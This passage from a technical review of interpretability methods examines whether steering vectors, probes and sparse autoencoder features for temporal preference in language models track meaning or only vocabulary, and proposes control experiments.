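Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the steering vector is still there at the end. The model scores each possible next word by comparing the final activation with an output vector u for that word. Apart from a final rescaling, steering therefore changes the word's score directly by

α(u·d)

This happens even if no later layer responds to the steering. Listing the words with the highest and lowest u·d shows what the vector promotes. If "years" and "later" are at one end and "now" is at the other, some of the effect may be direct. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher can add the vector at layer 40 and subtract it just before the model scores the next word. Any remaining change in the choices must come from how the layers in between responded to the vector, although they could be responding to vocabulary.

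#### Vectors from vocabulary and grammar

A vocabulary vector tests for word associations more broadly. One way to build it is from sentences that contain time words but don't differ in when anything happens, such as "The word 'years' is on the card" and "The word 'days' is on the card". If this vector u_time, scaled to length one, shifts the money choices as much as d does, the original result needs no temporal feature. The researcher can also remove it from the steering vector:

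d′ = d − (d·u_time)u_time

If d′ still changes the choices about as much, those word associations were not the main cause.

Grammar needs a similar check, since long-term answers may use the future tense more. A vector that only changed the tense could therefore make an answer sound more long-term to a judge. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for verb tense and aspect and used them to control both in generated text. They also found that the strength, location and duration of steering influence side effects such as changes of topic. Duration is a concern in Qwen3-32B because the vector is present at every generated token.

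#### Unrelated tasks

At the strongest settings, Mráz and Shenk added vectors that were 36–63% as long as the activations. Such a large addition may change much more than temporal preference. To find out, researchers should test the steered model on tasks that don't involve time, such as arithmetic, factual questions or choices between two dishes.

The closest available test is TravelPlanner, which asks for itineraries that respect a budget and other constraints. Mráz and Shenk ran 180 of its queries with steering at layer 40 and measured the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed. Moderate positive steering raised this share, while negative steering and the strongest positive steering (+128) lowered it. Mráz and Shenk suggest that steering at +128 had begun to make the text less coherent.

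A trip lasts only days, and the vector might have helped by making the text more systematic, so this result doesn't show that a longer time horizon improves planning. The fall at +128 is more informative. The multiplier of 1.12 comes from the same layer and strength, so the largest changes in preference occurred at a setting that also impaired another task. Results at strengths of 16 or less, where the vector is under 8% of the activation's length, would be easier to interpret.

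Related preferences need testing too. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) built a vector from prompts that elicit risk-seeking and risk-averse answers. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the models' discount rates, and steering towards risk aversion raised them. The vector had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money, and that effect varied by model.

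A vector built for risk can therefore change choices about time. The temporal vector might also affect choices about risk, by raising the probability the model assigns to a later payment arriving, which would look like patience in every money question. Offering the model gambles that all pay out today would show whether the temporal vector changes how the model responds to risk.

#### Prompting

A prompting baseline puts the size of the effect in context. If telling Qwen3-32B to think long-term moves the indifference multiplier as far as steering does, with less damage to other tasks, the vector has little practical advantage. This comparison wouldn't show what the vector represents, because an instruction can change both vocabulary and preferences. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* included comparisons with system prompts and finetuning, but later work unfortunately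 omitted the prompting baseline.

### Effects that vary between questions

Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets with two chat models. For each question, they varied the steering strength and measured the slope of the margin between the two answers. In several datasets, nearly half of the slopes were negative. The slopes for myopic-reward, the dataset closest to temporal preference, formed two separate clusters and had a low median.

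Tan and colleagues balanced the answer labels, A and B, when building the vectors, but the labels still explained much of this variation in some datasets. The vectors worked better in some datasets when the target answer was A, and in others when it was B. Balancing keeps the letter difference out of the vector, but it does not make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters.

The arithmetic for order bias also applies here. If steering raises the margin for the long-term option by 2 when its label is A and lowers it by 1 when its label is B, the average effect is +0.5 but the label effect is 1.5. Researchers should therefore report the change in the margin separately for each label and order, along with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The Qwen3 results are averages over questions, so they don't show that share.

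Later work has tried to predict which vectors will be reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of training prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were further apart.

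In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) reports the same two predictors across 36 datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun argues that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) extends the search for predictors to signal-to-noise ratios and the shape of the activation clouds.

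These measures would be worth computing for the temporal pairs. A researcher could build one vector for each of the ten implicit contrasts, such as fixing versus building, and check whether the vectors point in the same direction. If they don't, their average may work on some kinds of question and fail on others.

However, reliable steering is not evidence that a vector captures meaning. The activations for "A" and "B" are also far apart and differ in a consistent direction, so a vector for answer letters could satisfy both of Braun's criteria. The seven types of prompt often gave vectors pointing in different directions, but no type clearly outperformed the others. Since different vectors can steer the same behaviour about equally well, the success of one does not establish that the model itself uses that direction.

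## Checking features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers build probes and steering vectors from texts they choose and label themselves, so the results depend on those choices. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that finds directions in a model's activations without labels. If one of these directions responds to phrases about the future, it may still be following words instead of meaning, although it seems like better evidence that the model itself has a feature for time because nobody was looking for one. The way autoencoders learn may even encourage directions that follow words.

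### Rewriting an activation as a few features

The autoencoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers f, one for each feature:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The function σ replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either inactive or active to some degree. A second step rebuilds the activation from the features:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Apart from the constant b_dec, the rebuilt activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary, and it often contains 16,000 or more. Training minimises

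loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term of the training loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty for every active feature, which keeps their number small. Many recent autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 32, and set the rest to zero.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the penalty on active features favours words over ideas. Suppose the word "years" moves an activation by 3 along one direction. The idea of a distant outcome also moves it an overall distance of 3, but spread over 100 other directions (0.3 along each), because people can express the idea in many ways. If the directions are perpendicular and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the loss is lowest when each strength is reduced by 0.5, or set to zero if it was below that.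 The word keeps a strength of 2.5, while all 100 strengths for the idea become zero.

Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the recoverable part of the idea shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They present it as motivation for experiments, because a real autoencoder learns its directions, and one of them could represent an idea that always moves activations the same way. Time horizon may be such an idea, since a single direction separates long-term from short-term options well in the Qwen3 models.

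### What a label can show

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a language model describe what the texts have in common, for example "references to time". To score the description, they give it to a language model with new texts in which some tokens are marked, and ask the model to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature.

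Suppose a feature is most active on "a plan for the next 20 years", "where the company will be in a decade" and "savings that mature in 2050". A detector of time words and a representation of a distant time horizon would both respond strongly to these texts, so both would get the label "reference to time". Scoring the label on new texts doesn't separate them either, because distant outcomes usually come with time words there too. The label is also too vague, since it covers "this quarter" and could fit a feature that doesn't distinguish short horizons from long ones.

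A label can score well even if the feature reflects nothing that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted versions of the same models, a baseline also used for probes. The labels often scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. Good scores therefore require consistent token vectors but not a trained model.

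Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low when a feature responds to only one or a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. A feature with low entropy is probably a word detector, but high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is semantic. A feature that responds to "years", "decades", "2050" and "long-term" spreads its activation over several tokens and may still be detecting particular words. Entropy was also high throughout the control, where the tokens had no consistent vectors.

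### Inserting the words and removing them

A test based on a crossed design can separate a word detector from a representation of time horizon:

1. List the tokens on which the feature is most active on average.
2. Insert them into texts that have nothing to do with the future, such as "Whisk the eggs years with the sugar decades".
3. Express the concept without them, as in "Plant an oak for your great-grandchildren to climb".
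4. Compare the feature's activation on both kinds of text with its activation on ordinary long-term texts and on the unrelated texts before the insertion.
5. Amplify the feature while the model answers questions, and check whether its choices change or only its vocabulary.

Two features with the same label might give these activations:

| Text | Word detector | Time-horizon feature |
|---|---|---|
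| Unrelated | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unrelated, with time words inserted | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Long-term, without time words | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary long-term | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The inserted words produce 90% of the word detector's usual response (3.5 of 3.9) and about 3% of the other feature's. Inserting unrelated words such as "spoons" as well would help show whether a feature responds to any garbled sentence. The texts without time words also need variety, because if they all mention descendants, a feature for family would pass.

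An amplified feature acts as a steering vector, so it needs the same controls as other steering vectors. If amplifying it makes the model put "years" into recipes but doesn't change its choices between sums of money, the feature affects only vocabulary.

### The test on supposed reasoning features

Several earlier studies looked for features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and interpreted them as features for reasoning. But written reasoning also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let". Ma and colleagues tested whether these words were enough to activate the features, using six models and 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

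For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and general web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most, then inserted three of them into the web texts, either at the start, throughout the text or in place of other words. They also tried short sequences of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They measured the effect as

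d = (mean activation after − mean activation before) / standard deviation

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the insertions with a d of at least 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect. In the three main models, 23% to 66% showed a large effect, with a d of at least 0.8.

A feature can have a large d even when the tokens don't explain most of its activation on reasoning text. If a feature barely activates on web text, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a d of 1, although the same feature may reach 4 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, which makes a large d more likely to occur by chance. The 45–90% is therefore the share of features that respond to the tokens, and the tokens could fully explain far fewer.

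They then tested 248 of the features that had not responded. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detected, write texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning texts to avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 was judged a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to academic phrases like "We are given".

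The test is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also made the final judgement. Such a search might succeed against almost any feature. Running the test on a feature whose meaning is already known would show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could represent reasoning across many features at once. A model could also represent time in this way.

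Finally, amplifying each of three features in Gemma-3-12B lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper's abstract describes the effects of steering as minimal, which doesn't fit the first two figures. The added vector was twice as strong as the feature's maximum activation, so it may simply have damaged the model's answers. Repeating the test with a random vector would help to check this.

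### Rewarding features that persist

If ordinary autoencoders tend to learn features that track words, training with a different loss might produce features that track meaning. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that the topic of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar changes with every word. "Temporal" here refers to a token's position in the text, and the method has no particular connection to time horizon or to preferences over time.

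They set aside 20% of the features as high-level and train them to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own. The other 80% help to rebuild what is left. An added loss then encourages the high-level features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. If z_t is the list of their strengths at token t, and s is cosine similarity, its main term is

−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z^{(j)}_{t−1}) ]

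The sum runs over every text j in the training batch, including the token's own. The term is small when the features at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, features that never changed would make the term small.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with questions from MMLU. They trained probes on the features to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new autoencoders did better than two existing designs on the first two tasks, with little or no loss on the third. In plots, Pythia's high-level features grouped tokens by subject and question, and its low-level features grouped them by part of speech. Replacing the added loss with a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy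 in Pythia by 7 points for subject and 10 for question.

The new autoencoder reconstructs activations almost as accurately as the two existing designs. It recovered 75% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 75% and 76% for the existing designs, and 94% in Pythia's, compared with 95% for both. Training it takes more memory, however, because each batch must also hold the activations of the previous tokens.

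The method separates what changes slowly through a text from what changes quickly. This only roughly matches the distinction between meaning and wording, because formality and layout also stay constant through a text. When Bhalla and colleagues applied their features to pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a harmlessness dataset, the features labelled "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were more active on the rejected answers. They attribute this to the rejected answers being longer, with an average of 49 tokens compared with 38 for the chosen ones.

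Time horizon can change within a few words. In a question that offers "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years", a time-horizon feature should switch between the two options. The added loss discourages high-level features from changing this quickly, so someone looking for time horizon should search the low-level features too.

### Tracing a probe back to its features

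Researchers can trace a probe's score back to the features that raise or lower it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but rebuild the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Features from earlier layers can help rebuild the MLP output of later ones. By holding attention and the model's other nonlinear steps fixed, they could calculate how much each feature contributed to the probe's score.

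Some of the contributing features had little to do with the intended concept. One feature that counted towards truthfulness and against reasoning was active on common function words in texts on many subjects. Another appeared in the traces of 71 reasoning prompts but in none of the prompts that required only recall. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it probably reflected how the reasoning questions were phrased.

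Tracing a probe to its features can expose a weakness in the training data, as the toxicity probe shows. Palit and colleagues trained it on toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites. The rewrites keep the topic the same, which they say isolates the intent to harm, but they also remove the toxic wording, so the wording predicts the label well. The tracing led mostly to two features in the first layer, one active on insults about mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs.

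A probe that relies on word features is not necessarily an artefact. A model has to process "20 years" to represent an outcome as distant, so features for time words should contribute even to a good temporal probe. A more informative test is to trace the probe on options whose wording suggests a different timescale from their meaning, such as emergency repairs against flooding in 2080. If the features for "emergency" still determine the score, the probe is tracking vocabulary.

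The descriptions of the features also need checking. In its toxicity analysis, the paper describes one of the two first-layer features as a detector of expletives and slurs. In its sentiment analysis, it describes the same feature as a marker of film-review language, active almost equally on positive and negative reviews. Each description may fit the prompts studied, but neither is reliable as a general label.

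Palit and colleagues then removed features to test their effects. Removing those that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's next token lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Across the four concepts, removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it in 92–100% of cases and barely affected the probe scores. Much of this separation is expected, because the researchers had sorted the features by what they contributed to. The results still confirm that a probe can depend heavily on features that have no effect on the next token.

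### Auditing a preference direction

The averaging that produces a steering vector can also collect features unrelated to the intended concept. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, examined this for preference data, meaning pairs of responses in which one was chosen over the other. Preferences over time play no part in their study. They ranked the autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B by how much more often each was active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, averaged over many prompts. GPT-5 mini then described the 50 features at each end of the ranking and sorted them into four categories, along with 50 random features:

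| Category | Linked to chosen responses | Linked to rejected responses | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Discourse | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Grammatical | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Discourse features represent language used to manage the conversation, such as filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification. They were about twice as common at both ends of the ranking as in the random sample, while content features were much rarer. Only one of the features directly concerned safety.

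No human checked GPT-5 mini's labels, and such labels are weak evidence about any single feature. The random sample makes the overall comparison more credible, because GPT-5 mini labelled those features too. As Wedgwood and colleagues note, averaging over many prompts also favours features that are useful everywhere, and politeness is relevant to more conversations than any particular topic.

Even so, steering Gemma-2-9B by suppressing features linked to rejected responses raised its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4o, from 4.39 to 5.02, although its score on a similar test, AlpacaEval, fell from 21.1 to 20.0. A steering method can therefore raise a model's graded score while acting mostly on conversational style.

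A researcher could run the same audit on the temporal vectors by ranking features by how much more active they are on long-term options than on short-term ones, comparing the top 50 with a random sample, and running the insertion test on any that appear to concern time. If most of the top features reflected planning language or abstraction, that would support Mráz and Shenk's concern that their vector shifts a broader style of answering. Removing those features' directions from the vector and steering again would show how much of the effect depends on them. Qwen3-8B would be a practical place to start because it has public autoencoders and is between the two studied models in size.
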